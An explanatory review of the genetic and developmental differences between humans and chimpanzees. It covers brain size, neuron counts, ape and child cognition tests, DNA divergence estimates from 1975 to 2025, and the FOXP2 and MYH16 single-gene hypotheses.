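# How many genetic and developmental changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition

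## What has to be explained, and the biology needed to follow it

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived in Africa roughly six million years ago. The two lineages have since diverged in body, brain and behaviour, and the inherited part of that divergence comes from changes in DNA. Since the 1970s, geneticists and developmental biologists have tried to work out which of those changes gave humans their cognitive abilities, such as language, mathematics, long-range planning and building up knowledge over generations. How many changes it took is a separate question, and a handful of large changes would mean a very different evolutionary history from several thousand small ones.

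The number of changes also matters to an argument about intelligence in general. If a few changes turned an ape's mind into a human one, general intelligence may rest on one or a very few mechanisms, a "secret sauce" that AI designers might also find. If thousands of changes each did a little, a secret sauce looks less likely.

### Six million years and a brain three times as large

The best current estimate is that humans and chimpanzees separated 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. It comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025), which used almost gapless chromosome sequences from six ape species. Other methods give different dates, and the review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists estimates from 5 million to 10.6 million years, so six million is a working figure.

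A chimpanzee's braincase holds 405 millilitres on average and a living human's 1,330, according to Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The growth came late and unevenly. *Australopithecus afarensis*, an upright-walking relative from 3.9 to 3 million years ago, averaged 446 millilitres, only slightly more than a chimpanzee. *Homo erectus* averaged 959 and Neanderthals 1,415. Tattersall and colleagues argue that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. If so, a single mutation is a poor explanation for the increase, although lineages with a recent common ancestor could have inherited some of the same genetic variants favouring larger brains. Brain size and behaviour also did not always change together. The first stone tools appeared without a sudden increase in brain volume, and the average human brain has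 shrunk since the last ice age, when it was 1,499 millilitres.

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, are harder to measure than volume. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes a way to count brain cells by grinding the tissue into a uniform suspension. By this method, the average adult male brain has 86 billion neurons. Of these, 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet on which perception, planning and language depend. For the chimpanzee cortex, *Developmental mechanisms underlying the evolution of human cortical circuits* (Vanderhaeghen and Polleux, 2023) gives 6 billion neurons, while *Human-specific genetic hallmarks in neocortical development* (Tynianskaia and Heide, 2024) gives 7.4 billion. The higher figure is exactly twice the 3.7 billion that *Cortical cell and neuron density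 estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* (Collins, Turner and colleagues, 2016) estimated for half the cortex of a single animal.

The human figures are also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had twice as many as others. A human cortex probably has two to three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but the available counts don't support a more precise estimate.

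Extrapolating the trend across other primates to a brain of 1.5 kilograms predicts 93 billion neurons, close to the human 86 billion. Herculano-Houzel concluded from this that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain and not a new kind of organ. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) supports this view, reporting that the prefrontal region, which matters for planning and social behaviour, holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. It is easier to imagine a small genetic change producing more of everything than producing a redesign. But neuron counts do not measure the connections between neurons. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux cite an estimate that human pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive about twice as many synapses (contacts from other neurons) as those of any other primate.

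### What apes and small children can do

A group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig tried to measure the mental gap directly. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old German children. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world and six with other minds. In a typical task, an experimenter behind a window hid a reward, and the child or ape chose a hiding place by putting a finger through a hole. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, over several days.

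The study was designed to compare two hypotheses. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes on all tasks by a similar margin. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, children who have not started school should outperform the apes on the social tasks and match them on the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on the battery's six scales.

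| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (reading others' goals and gaze) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks children averaged 74 per cent and chimpanzees 36. Among the physical tasks, chimpanzees did far better at using a stick to rake in a reward (74 per cent against 23), and they also led at following a reward as its container changed place and at adding quantities. Children led on object permanence (keeping track of a reward that moves out of sight) and on three tasks that required working out a cause before acting, such as inferring from a rattle which cup held the reward. The two species did equally well on one social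 task, pointing to a cup to get its contents.

Herrmann and colleagues took the pattern as strong support for the second hypothesis. They conceded that the children's lead on causal tasks allows another reading, in which humans specialise in grasping hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. The size of the social gap also depends heavily on the social learning scale, which consisted of three trials in which a person demonstrated a solution and the participant could copy it. Without that scale, the children's lead on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

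Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, attacked this whole style of research. WPSU (2017), a public radio station, quoted their central charge that no direct comparison reporting human superiority had matched apes and humans on testing environment and preparation. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that earlier studies with the same social tasks showed no significant effect of using a human instead of an ape as partner, and that the children were shyer than the apes when they met new people and objects. This answers the suspicion that the apes were ill at ease, but not the point about upbringing, since a German two-year-old has spent a lifetime in a human family, with people who point at things and show how they work. The physical scores, on which chimpanzees did about as well as the children despite any such handicap, are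 the more reliable half of the result.

If the cultural reading is right, genetic changes only have to explain why a human child learns unusually well from other people. Teaching, language and accumulated knowledge then produce much of the remaining difference between an adult chimpanzee and a physicist. Herculano-Houzel's account, which doesn't require a special social faculty, treats the human advantage as one of degree. It suggests that the gains from extra neurons may grow faster than their number because neurons work in combination.

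### DNA, genes and how changes spread

DNA is a long chain of four chemical bases, A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, and most cells carry two copies, one from each parent. A gene, in the narrow sense, is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA, a related molecule, and translates the RNA three bases at a time. Each triplet specifies one amino acid, and the chain of amino acids folds into the protein. A single changed base can swap one amino acid for another or cut the protein short. It can also leave the protein unchanged, since several triplets specify the same amino acid. Human cognition does not come from having many more genes than other apes. Yoo and colleagues counted between 22,114 and 23,735 protein-coding genes in each ape genome and found counterparts for at least 99 per cent of human ones.

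A neuron and a liver cell carry the same genes but use them differently. Gene regulation is the control of which genes a cell reads, when and how strongly. Much of it depends on enhancers, stretches of DNA outside genes that raise a gene's activity in particular cells at particular times. A changed protein can cause side effects wherever the body uses it, whereas a changed enhancer may alter only one tissue for a few weeks of development. In *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, Song, Greenberg and colleagues report from studies of several vertebrates that more than 80 per cent of adaptive changes fall outside protein-coding sequence. The narrower effects of enhancer changes may explain why.

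A mutation is a change in DNA that a child inherits but its parents did not. It can replace one base with another, add or remove a stretch of DNA, or duplicate a gene. Song and colleagues estimate that each person has about 50 new mutations. Most have little or no effect, and these neutral mutations spread or vanish by chance alone. A mutation is called fixed once everyone in the species has it.

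A population of *N* people carries 2*N* copies of any stretch of DNA, so a new neutral mutation starts as one copy in 2*N* and has a 1/(2*N*) chance of becoming fixed. If each copy gains μ mutations per generation, the population gains 2*N*μ, of which 2*N*μ × 1/(2*N*) = μ will eventually become fixed, whatever the population's size. Fifty new mutations per person is 25 per genome copy, and six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years each. Chance alone would therefore give the human line about six million fixed changes, plus more from variation that already existed in the ancestral population.

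Natural selection shifts these odds. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of fixation, but in a population of 10,000 that is 400 times the neutral chance. Selection also removes harmful mutations, so DNA that stays the same across many species probably does something useful.

A fixed difference between humans and chimpanzees may have arisen on either line. Geneticists tell which by comparing both species with a more distant relative, such as the gorilla. If the gorilla matches the chimpanzee but not the human, the change most likely happened on the human line and is called human-specific.

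### How a cortex grows

Early in pregnancy, the future cortex is a thin wall of stem cells, called radial glia, around a fluid-filled cavity. At first, most of them divide into two more stem cells, so each round of division doubles the pool. Then they start producing neurons, a process called neurogenesis. Tynianskaia and Heide explain that radial glia can divide only at the inner surface of the wall, where space runs out. Some of their descendants avoid this limit by moving outward and dividing there. The most prolific of these are the outer radial glia, which many researchers regard as the key to a large, folded cortex.

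New neurons migrate towards the outside of the wall. The earliest settle in the deep layers and later ones travel past them, so the six layers of the cortex fill from the inside out. The neurons of the upper layers, which mostly connect one part of the cortex with another, come last. Each neuron then grows an axon, which sends signals, and branching dendrites, which receive them. Synapses form in excess, and the brain later prunes many of them. Myelin, a fatty sheath, wraps the axons and speeds their signals. Human neurons keep maturing into the third decade of life, Song and colleagues note, and the prefrontal areas finish last.

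The order of these steps affects the count of changes, because later steps multiply the effect of an early change. Going from 7.4 billion cortical neurons to 16 billion takes 1.1 doublings, and going from 6 billion takes 1.4. One or two extra rounds of division in the founding stem cells could in principle produce the human number, and a small shift in timing might be enough to cause them. The extra neurons might not, however, connect into anything like a human cortex.

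### Five ways to count the changes

"How many changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition?" can mean at least five things.

1. *All DNA differences.* There are tens of millions, and sequencing counts them directly.
2. *Differences with any biological effect.* Song and colleagues expect most human-specific variants to have little or none. Finding the exceptions takes experiments in cells or animals.
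3. *Changes that selection favoured.* Researchers infer these from statistical traces, such as a stretch of DNA that stayed constant in other mammals and then changed fast in humans.
4. *Changes that act in the brain.* These alter how brain cells form, connect or work.
5. *Changes without which human cognition would be missing.* This is what most people who ask the question want to know.

The five counts do not all fit inside one another. Selection favoured changes in the skeleton as well as the brain. Song and colleagues report that fast-changing stretches of human DNA cluster near variants that affect the body proportions of upright walking. A change that alters the brain can also spread by chance rather than selection. We can therefore infer little about the fifth count from a long list of selected changes, or of changes active in neurons, alone.

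The number of changes that separate human from chimpanzee cognition may not have a definite value, because genes interact. If either of two changes were enough to enlarge the cortex, reversing just one would have no effect. Testing them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither is necessary, even though the cortex needs at least one of them. If instead each change worked only in combination with the other, reversing either would undo the enlargement, so both would appear necessary. Yet adding just one to a chimpanzee genome would have no effect, so both would appear useless when tested that way. If there were a thousand changes, each with a tiny effect, the loss of any one might go unnoticed.

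The effect of one gene can depend on another. *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that only humans have, increases the number of outer radial glia in the embryonic mouse cortex. Tynianskaia and Heide describe an experiment in which this increase was larger when *GLUD2*, a gene that other apes also have, was present. The human gene's share of the joint effect can't be given as a single number. They also complain that most laboratories study such genes one at a time, often in animals only distantly related to humans.

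The question has a clearer answer once the starting point and standard of success are specified. We could look for the smallest set of changes that would give a chimpanzee human-level cognition if it had a human upbringing, or for the fewest reversals that would take that cognition away from a human. The second answer could be one, because damage to a single gene can cause severe intellectual disability even if that gene played no part in separating the species. Nobody can run the first experiment, which would involve more than a million combinations even for 20 candidate changes.

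## Counting the DNA differences, 1975 to 2025

In the early 1970s, biologists could compare proteins but could not read long stretches of DNA. Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson, at the University of California, Berkeley, combined protein data with an indirect test of the DNA. They reported in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975) that humans and chimpanzees are about 99 per cent identical. Later work has put the difference at between 1 per cent and about 15 per cent. Most of these figures are correct, and they differ because the studies counted different things.

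### How King and Wilson reached 99 per cent

The most direct evidence came from 13 proteins whose amino-acid sequences other researchers had already published for both species. *Apes and Humans are 99% similar* (2012), a course page from Memorial University of Newfoundland, reports 19 differences among 2,633 amino acids, which makes the proteins 99.3 per cent identical.

King and Wilson extended the comparison to 44 proteins by electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls proteins through a gel. They estimated that only 27 per cent of amino-acid changes alter a protein's speed. For an average protein, the human and chimpanzee versions had a 0.52 chance of moving at the same speed. If changes fall at random and an average protein has *m* of them, the chance that none alters its speed is e^(−0.27*m*). Setting this equal to 0.52 gives about 2.4 changes per protein. The proteins averaged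 293 amino acids, so the rate is 8.2 changes per thousand amino acids, close to the figure from the sequences.

To compare DNA, they measured the temperature at which paired strands separate, which is lower when the strands are mismatched. Human strands paired with chimpanzee strands separated at a temperature about 1.1°C lower than human strands paired with each other. Each degree corresponds to roughly 1 per cent mismatch, so the DNA differed by about 1.1 per cent. A fourth test, which used antibodies to compare proteins, was consistent with the others.

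These numbers looked too small. Zoologists at the time placed humans and chimpanzees in separate families, yet the genetic distance between them was less than that between fruit-fly species that look identical. *Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution* (Carr, 2010) shows this with a diagram from the original paper. Proteins had also changed by about the same amount on both lines, although King and Wilson thought that humans had changed far more than chimpanzees in body and way of life. As *Evolution at Two Levels* (Carroll, 2005) summarizes, they therefore proposed that anatomy and way of life evolve more often through changes in the control of genes than through changes in proteins. They thought a small number of such mutations might be enough to explain the differences between humans and chimpanzees. They mainly suspected rearrangements of the chromosomes, which can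 place a gene under new control.

The fruit flies are a good reason to doubt that the number of protein changes predicts how different two species will look. They are weaker evidence that changes in gene regulation explain the differences, a conclusion King and Wilson reached largely by elimination. Even 99 per cent identity leaves enough protein change to matter, since 2.4 changes in an average protein add up to tens of thousands across the genome. Later research, including the vertebrate studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, has still favoured regulation. It has given less support to rearrangements. Yoo and colleagues found that the human line has only about a fifth of the inversions (stretches of chromosome that have flipped end to end) expected from its length.

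### The chimpanzee genome of 2005

Direct counting began with *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005). The draft sequence came from Clint, a captive male chimpanzee of West African descent, and covered about 94 per cent of the genome. The consortium aligned 2.4 billion bases with their human counterparts and found that 1.23 per cent differed, or about 35 million single-base differences across the whole genome.

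Some of these differences do not separate the species, because a human copy and a chimpanzee copy also differ wherever one of them carries a variant that only part of its own species has. The consortium estimated that such variants make up 14 to 22 per cent of the total, which puts the fixed differences at 1.06 per cent or less, or 27 to 30 million bases.

The draft also revealed about five million insertions and deletions, places where one genome has bases that the other lacks. Together they contain some 90 million bases, about 3 per cent of each genome. Nearly half are a single base long and 96 per cent are shorter than 20 bases, but the roughly 70,000 that are longer than 80 bases contain most of the affected sequence. Insertions and deletions are much rarer than single-base changes but account for more than twice as many of the differing bases.

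In 13,454 genes that the consortium could match reliably, 29 per cent of the proteins were identical. The typical protein had two amino-acid differences, one from each lineage. *Eighty percent of proteins are different between humans and chimpanzees* makes the same kind of comparison sound dramatic, but its figure is compatible with 99 per cent identity because a protein several hundred amino acids long counts as different if just one of them has changed.

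In estimates by Demuth and colleagues, charted in Science in 2007, the human line gained 689 whole genes and lost 86, while the chimpanzee line gained 26 and lost 729. These numbers are uncertain because the 2005 draft broke recently duplicated DNA into fragments, and a copy missing from the assembly can look like a lost gene. Using complete genomes, Yoo and colleagues predicted slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost in each ape relative to humans. A few gene copies found only in humans are now leading candidates for a role in brain growth.

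### Why the percentage went up

Before a computer program can compare two genomes, it has to align them, matching each stretch with its counterpart. Marçais, Delcher and colleagues (2018), in *MUMmer4*, tested a new alignment program on improved versions of the human and chimpanzee genomes. They matched 2.78 billion bases, 16 per cent more than the 2005 comparison, and found 98.07 per cent identity, a difference of 1.93 per cent compared with 1.23 per cent in 2005. They attributed the rise to the additional sequence and to their method, which probably counted more small insertions and deletions as mismatches.

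The share of unmatched DNA depends on which genome is the starting point. About 9.9 per cent of the human sequence had no match in the chimpanzee sequence, but only 4.2 per cent of the chimpanzee sequence had none in the human. The paper therefore describes the two species' DNA as 98 per cent identical over 96 per cent of its length in one passage, and over almost 90 per cent of the human genome in another.

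The complete genomes of 2025 closed most of the gaps that had made such comparisons unreliable. Yoo and colleagues combined highly accurate long DNA reads with a second kind that included reads of more than 100,000 bases, long enough to span many repeats. They assembled the copies inherited from each parent separately, and across six ape species they read 215 of 290 chromosomes from end to end without a gap. Half of the sequence in the 2005 chimpanzee draft lay in unbroken pieces of at least 15,700 bases, compared with over 140 million bases in the 2025 chimpanzee genome.

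The number of single-base differences hardly changed. The alignment tables published by Yoo and colleagues imply that humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.3 per cent of the bases that align one to one on the autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y), or 33 to 34 million bases. The 2005 count was 35 million for the whole genome. Their supplement also compares the genomes in windows of a million bases and prints a difference of 0.15 to 0.16 per cent. This must be a tenfold error, since it would make a chimpanzee as close to a human as another human is, so the calculated value appears to have been 1.5 to 1.6 per cent.

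The measured amount of DNA that cannot be matched between species did grow. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either failed to align or did not align one to one, with the highest values for the gorilla. In the tables, the figure for the chimpanzee is 11 to 15 per cent of the human autosomes, depending on the alignment method.

### How 1, 4 and 15 per cent can all be right

The "1 per cent" is the share of single bases that differ where the two genomes align. Adding the inserted and deleted bases found in the 2005 draft chimpanzee genome raises the figure to about 4 per cent. The "15 per cent" is the share of human DNA for which a program finds no unique counterpart in the chimpanzee, and most of those bases did not mutate one by one. A single event that inserts 10,000 bases adds nothing to the first measure but adds 10,000 differences to each of the other two.

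Repeats especially inflate the largest figure. They make up more than half of an ape's autosomes, and some consist of a short sequence copied thousands of times in a row. Suppose the human genome has 1,000 copies at one place and the chimpanzee genome has 1,500. At least 500 chimpanzee copies have no human counterpart, and the alignment program can't determine which of the others correspond. In the alignment that gave 15 per cent, about 9 per cent of the human DNA had no match, and the other 6 per cent had matches that were not one to one. Yoo and colleagues attribute the unpaired DNA partly to fast-changing regions and partly to the technical limits of aligning repeats.

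The best check is to run the same test on two humans. When Yoo and colleagues aligned two complete human genomes, 7 to 11 per cent of the autosomal DNA also could not be matched one to one.

| What is counted | Human and chimpanzee | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Single bases that differ in aligned DNA | 1.2 to 1.6% | about 0.16% |
| Single bases plus inserted and deleted bases (2005 draft) | about 4% | not given |
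| Human autosomal DNA without a one-to-one match (2025) | 11 to 15% | 7 to 11% |

With either alignment method, comparing a human genome with a chimpanzee's leaves only about 4 percentage points more DNA unpaired than comparing it with another human's. Much of the "15 per cent" is therefore DNA that varies so much between individuals, or aligns so badly, that it barely distinguishes the species. Single-base differences distinguish them much more clearly, because they are eight to ten times as common between a human and a chimpanzee as between two humans.

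Chimpanzees also vary among themselves, more in some regions than in others. The chimpanzee consortium found that two genome copies from West African chimpanzees differ at 0.08 per cent of bases, similar to human populations, and two from central African chimpanzees at 0.18 per cent. Yoo and colleagues report a higher figure, 0.27 per cent, between the two copies in a single western chimpanzee, probably because their comparison included more of the difficult, variable DNA. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which separated about 1.7 million years ago, differ by 0.42 per cent (Mao, Catacchio and colleagues, *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution*, 2021), about a third of the human–chimpanzee difference.

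### How many differences belong to the human line

The 27 to 30 million fixed differences arose on the human and chimpanzee lineages, which have had the same time to change. The 2005 comparison found no significant difference between the two in how fast proteins had evolved relative to silent sites. Halving the total gives about 14 million changes on the human side. Half of the five million insertions and deletions would add at most 2.5 million more, because some of those still vary within a species.

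Some of the 14 million began before the split, as variants in the ancestral population, with one version later becoming fixed in humans and the other in chimpanzees. In a population that behaves like *N* randomly breeding individuals, two copies of a DNA stretch last shared an ancestor 2*N* generations earlier on average. Yoo and colleagues estimate *N* for the common ancestor at 115,600 or 198,000, depending on which species they include in the model. Two copies would then have been diverging for 231,000 to 396,000 generations before the split, compared with about 240,000 since. If so, about half or more of the 14 million began as variation in the ancestor. The rest, at most about 7 million, is close to the six million that mutation and chance alone would have produced on the human line.

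The same ancestral variation makes it harder to tell which line a change occurred on. Yoo and colleagues infer that 39.5 per cent of the autosomal genome has a family tree that differs from the order in which the species separated. In such regions, human DNA may be closer to the gorilla's than to the chimpanzee's, so using the gorilla as a reference can assign a change to the wrong line. These errors matter little for a total in the millions, but they can mislead anyone studying a single candidate change.

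### How many could have an effect

Biologists disagree about how much of the human genome is functional, meaning that its exact sequence matters to the organism. Comparisons across mammals commonly suggest 5 to 10 per cent. If the 14 million differences were spread evenly over the genome, up to 1.4 million would lie in functional DNA. The true number must be lower, because selection removes many harmful changes from functional DNA before they spread.

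This filter can be strong in protein-coding genes. The chimpanzee consortium divided the number of changes that alter an amino acid by the number of sites where such a change is possible, and did the same for silent changes, which leave the protein unchanged. If selection affected neither, the two rates would be equal. The amino-acid rate was only 0.23 of the silent rate, which implies that selection had eliminated 77 per cent of amino-acid changes. The true share may be higher, because silent sites had changed less than nearby DNA within the same genes, so some silent changes must also be harmful.

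The low estimate is about 160,000 changes on the human line, assuming that 5 per cent of the genome is functional and that the protein filter applies to all functional DNA. The range of 160,000 to 1.4 million is wide because neither the amount of functional DNA nor the strength of selection on regulatory sequence is well established. Even a change in functional DNA can have no effect, as when an enhancer works equally well with either base.

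Several patterns in the data support the view that most differences do nothing. Single-base differences are most common where mutation is fastest. The consortium found a quarter of them at sites where a C stands next to a G, although these sites make up only 2 per cent of the aligned bases. A C in that position often carries a chemical tag that makes it prone to turn into a T. The Y chromosome differs by 1.9 per cent and the X by 0.94 per cent, as one would expect if mutations are more common in sperm than in eggs. Larger changes also seem to be rare in important DNA. Mao and colleagues found that only 148 of the 5,569 insertions and deletions longer than 50 bases that had become fixed in bonobos overlapped functional parts of genes.

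### How many did selection favour

The consortium counted 38,773 amino-acid differences in its 13,454 genes. Scaling this up to all protein-coding genes, halving it to estimate the human line's share and removing variants that are not fixed leaves roughly 25,000 amino-acid changes on the human line. This assumes that the missing genes resemble those counted, which is doubtful because the missing genes include fast-changing families such as those for smell and immunity.

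To estimate how many of these changes selection had favoured, the consortium compared differences between the species with variants common among living people. A beneficial mutation spreads quickly, so it spends little time as a variant that only some people carry, but once everyone carries it, it remains as a difference between the species. Favourable amino-acid changes should therefore make the ratio of amino-acid to silent changes higher between species than within a species. An earlier study had found ratios of 0.34 and 0.20 respectively, and inferred that selection drove about 35 per cent of amino-acid changes. With far more genes, the consortium found statistically indistinguishable ratios of 0.23 between species and 0.21 to 0.23 within humans.

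The best estimate from this test is thus close to zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to include many adaptive changes. The confidence intervals for common variants put the share of amino-acid changes driven by selection at up to 5 per cent using data from people of European ancestry, and up to 10 per cent using African data. On the human line, those upper limits correspond to 1,250 and 2,500 changes, whereas the older figure of 35 per cent would give nearly 9,000. The test can also miss adaptive changes, because mildly harmful variants sometimes become common without reaching fixation, which raises the ratio within humans and hides some of the adaptive excess.

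Changes outside proteins are harder to test, because there is no equally clear set of silent sites to compare them with. If at least 80 per cent of adaptive changes are non-coding in humans, as in the vertebrates mentioned earlier, the total is at least five times the protein figure. An upper protein figure of 2,500 then gives a total of about 12,500 adaptive changes, and the older estimate of 35 per cent gives more than 40,000. These extrapolations, from one test and a ratio that comes partly from other species, make thousands of adaptive changes plausible but don't rule out a much smaller number. Another approach is to search for individual regulatory changes, such as those in human accelerated regions, instead of estimating the total.

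The protein groups that evolved fastest in both species are mainly involved in immunity, reproduction and smell, while those for neurogenesis and for signalling between neurons changed less than average. The consortium found seven groups of genes that had evolved faster in humans than in chimpanzees, against four expected by chance. The strongest case was a set of 348 genes for transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and control other genes, which had 47 per cent more amino-acid changes in humans. That result fits King and Wilson's hypothesis about gene regulation, but it rests on few changes, and the consortium said that more data were needed to confirm it.

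## Single-gene explanations and what became of them, 2001 to 2026

Biologists could not learn which differences mattered by counting them, so many started from individual genes. The leads often came from medicine. If a mutation takes away speech or shrinks the brain, the gene it damages looks like a candidate for the one that created human speech or the large human brain. Between 2001 and 2005, researchers made this kind of case for *FOXP2*, *ASPM* and *MCPH1*, and also made a case for *MYH16*, a jaw-muscle gene that no longer works in humans.

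### FOXP2 and speech

*FOXP2* encodes a transcription factor. It drew attention because 15 members of a London family, known as the KE family, had a severe speech disorder that spanned three generations. In 2001, a team including the geneticist Simon Fisher traced the disorder to a single changed base in one of each affected person's two copies of the gene. Fisher (2019) describes affected family members as having trouble with the rapid, coordinated movements of fluent speech and with producing and understanding language. Doctors have since found dozens of other mutations in the gene. Losing one working copy can badly disrupt speech while affecting general cognition much less.

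The press called FOXP2 the language gene. In *A single gene called FOXP2 differs by just two amino acids between humans and chimpanzees*, Charles (2026) explains why this label was misleading. Early reports described the family's problem as grammatical, but a 1998 study found that every affected member struggled to repeat words and to make quick sequences of mouth and face movements.

The evolutionary claim about FOXP2 dates from 2002. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2 protein* (Bornschein, Zeberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that only three of the protein's 715 amino acids differ between humans and mice, and that two of those changes arose on the human line after the split from chimpanzees. Humans and mice separated about 96 million years ago, so their two lines total about 192 million years of evolution. If the three changes had fallen at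 random over that time, the chance of at least two landing in the last six million years of the human line would be only about 0.3 per cent. Selection could explain this clustering, but so could a period in which the protein's exact sequence mattered less.

A team led by Wolfgang Enard also reported that the changes in *FOXP2* had spread recently, in a selective sweep. When a beneficial mutation spreads fast, the DNA around it spreads too and replaces other versions. New mutations then arise, each rare at first. A statistic called Tajima's D detects this pattern by comparing the average number of differences between two copies of a DNA stretch with the number expected from how many sites vary in the whole sample. It is negative when more of the variants are rare than expected. Enard's team dated the sweep to within the past 200,000 years, which suggested that *FOXP2* had given *Homo sapiens*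 modern language.

Ancient DNA undermined that date in 2007, when researchers found both amino-acid changes in DNA from Neanderthal bones. By most estimates, Neanderthals had split from our ancestors more than 500,000 years ago. Some geneticists proposed an older sweep. Others looked for a different target of selection, and in 2013 one team suggested a variant in an intron, a part of the gene that the cell cuts out before making protein. Neanderthals lack this variant, and it may change how strongly cells express *FOXP2*.

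The evidence for the sweep itself then failed to hold up. It had come from three introns in 20 people. *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test on the whole gene in much larger samples. When Africans and non-Africans were pooled in roughly the original proportions, Tajima's D was −1.31, among the lowest 5 per cent of values in the genome. Tested separately, the two groups gave −0.57 and −0.66, both ordinary values. Pooling had also lowered the average for the rest of the genome to −0.76, compared with −0.43 in Africans and −0.16 in non-Africans. A few Africans in a mostly Eurasian sample carry many variants that nobody else in the sample has, and these resemble the rare new variants that follow a sweep.

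In the second of the two datasets, however, the three original introns still gave an extreme value among non-Africans. But a sweep limited to non-Africans could not explain an ability that all people share. The intron variant could not explain it either, because 43 per cent of gene copies among the ‡Khomani San of southern Africa have the older version.

The two amino-acid changes may still have had an effect. Bornschein and colleagues point out that traces of selection from before the Neanderthal split would almost certainly have faded by now, so their absence is uninformative. Atkinson and colleagues tried a different test, suited to older selection, but the result was inconclusive. Researchers also cannot study people who lack the changes, because none of the 125,642 people with sequenced genes had the ancestral amino acid at either position.

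Mice provide most of the remaining evidence. In 2009, a Leipzig team edited the mouse's own gene to encode both human amino acids. Most of roughly 300 measurements matched those in ordinary mice, according to Charles, but neurons in the striatum, a deep structure that helps control movement and form habits, grew longer branches. The pups' calls were also slightly lower in pitch, but a 2015 study found no such difference in the calls of adult males.

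The striatal neurons also showed stronger long-term depression, a weakening of synapses after intense stimulation that is one way brains adjust with experience. Bornschein and colleagues made mice with each change separately. The change at position 303 produced the whole effect. They detected none from the change at position 325, which also occurs in carnivores and birds. The samples were small, with eight and twelve recordings. By contrast, *Impaired Synaptic Plasticity and Motor Learning in Mice with a Point Mutation* reports that mice with the KE family's mutation have no long-term depression in part of the striatum and learn fast movements less well.

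*FOXP2* therefore still looks important for the circuits that learn skilled movements, including vocal ones. Zebra finches with less of the protein learn more variable songs, so this role is much older than language. The human version may have adjusted this role, but no experiment has shown an effect on language. Ordinary variation in the gene does not seem to affect language much either. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences in Language Development* tested 13 variants in 812 people and found no link with language ability.

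Many living people have inherited some Neanderthal DNA, but almost none of it lies in a large region around *FOXP2*, and this absence remains unexplained. Song and colleagues consider it consistent with a special role for modern human versions of the gene. But the two well-known amino acid changes cannot be the reason, because Neanderthals had them too. The region also extends well beyond *FOXP2*.

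### MYH16 and the jaw

In 2004, a team led by Hansell Stedman reported that all humans have a broken copy of *MYH16*. The gene makes a myosin, one of the motor proteins of muscle, which gives many other mammals a powerful bite. The human copy has lost two bases, which shifts every later triplet and soon produces a stop signal. The team dated the loss to 2.4 million years ago, shortly before *Homo erectus* appeared with a lighter jaw and a larger braincase. They suggested that weaker jaw muscles may have put less tension on the growing skull and let the brain expand. Hawks recalls in *The real story of myosin, jaw muscles, and ancient brains* that the biologist Sean Carroll went further, suggesting that the loss might have helped speech evolve.

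The estimated date of the gene's loss is sensitive to the rate at which it gained amino-acid changes. A working gene gains them at some fraction *f* of the neutral rate, because selection removes most of them, whereas a nonfunctional gene gains them at the full rate. If the gene lost its function *t* years ago on a lineage *T* years long, its average rate *r* over the whole lineage, as a share of the neutral rate, is [*f*(*T* − *t*) + *t*]/*T*, so *t* = *T*(*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). If *T* is 6.5 million years and *f* is 0.2, for example, an average rate of 0.5 dates the loss to 2.4 million years ago, and a rate of 0.85 dates it to 5.3 million. The rate is hard to estimate precisely because a single gene has few mutations.

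Using much more of the gene's sequence, George Perry, Brian Verrelli and Anne Stone dated its loss to 5.3 million years ago in *Comparative analyses reveal a complex history of molecular evolution for human MYH16* (2005), though different parts of the gene gave conflicting rates. If their date is right, our ancestors lived for some three million years with weak jaw myosin and brains hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. The same group returned to the question in 2015. *The ancient sarcomeric myosins found in specialized muscles* (Lee, Karabina and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the outcome, placing the loss after the split from chimpanzees and before the split from Neanderthals. That range includes the original estimate of 2.4 million years and many other dates.

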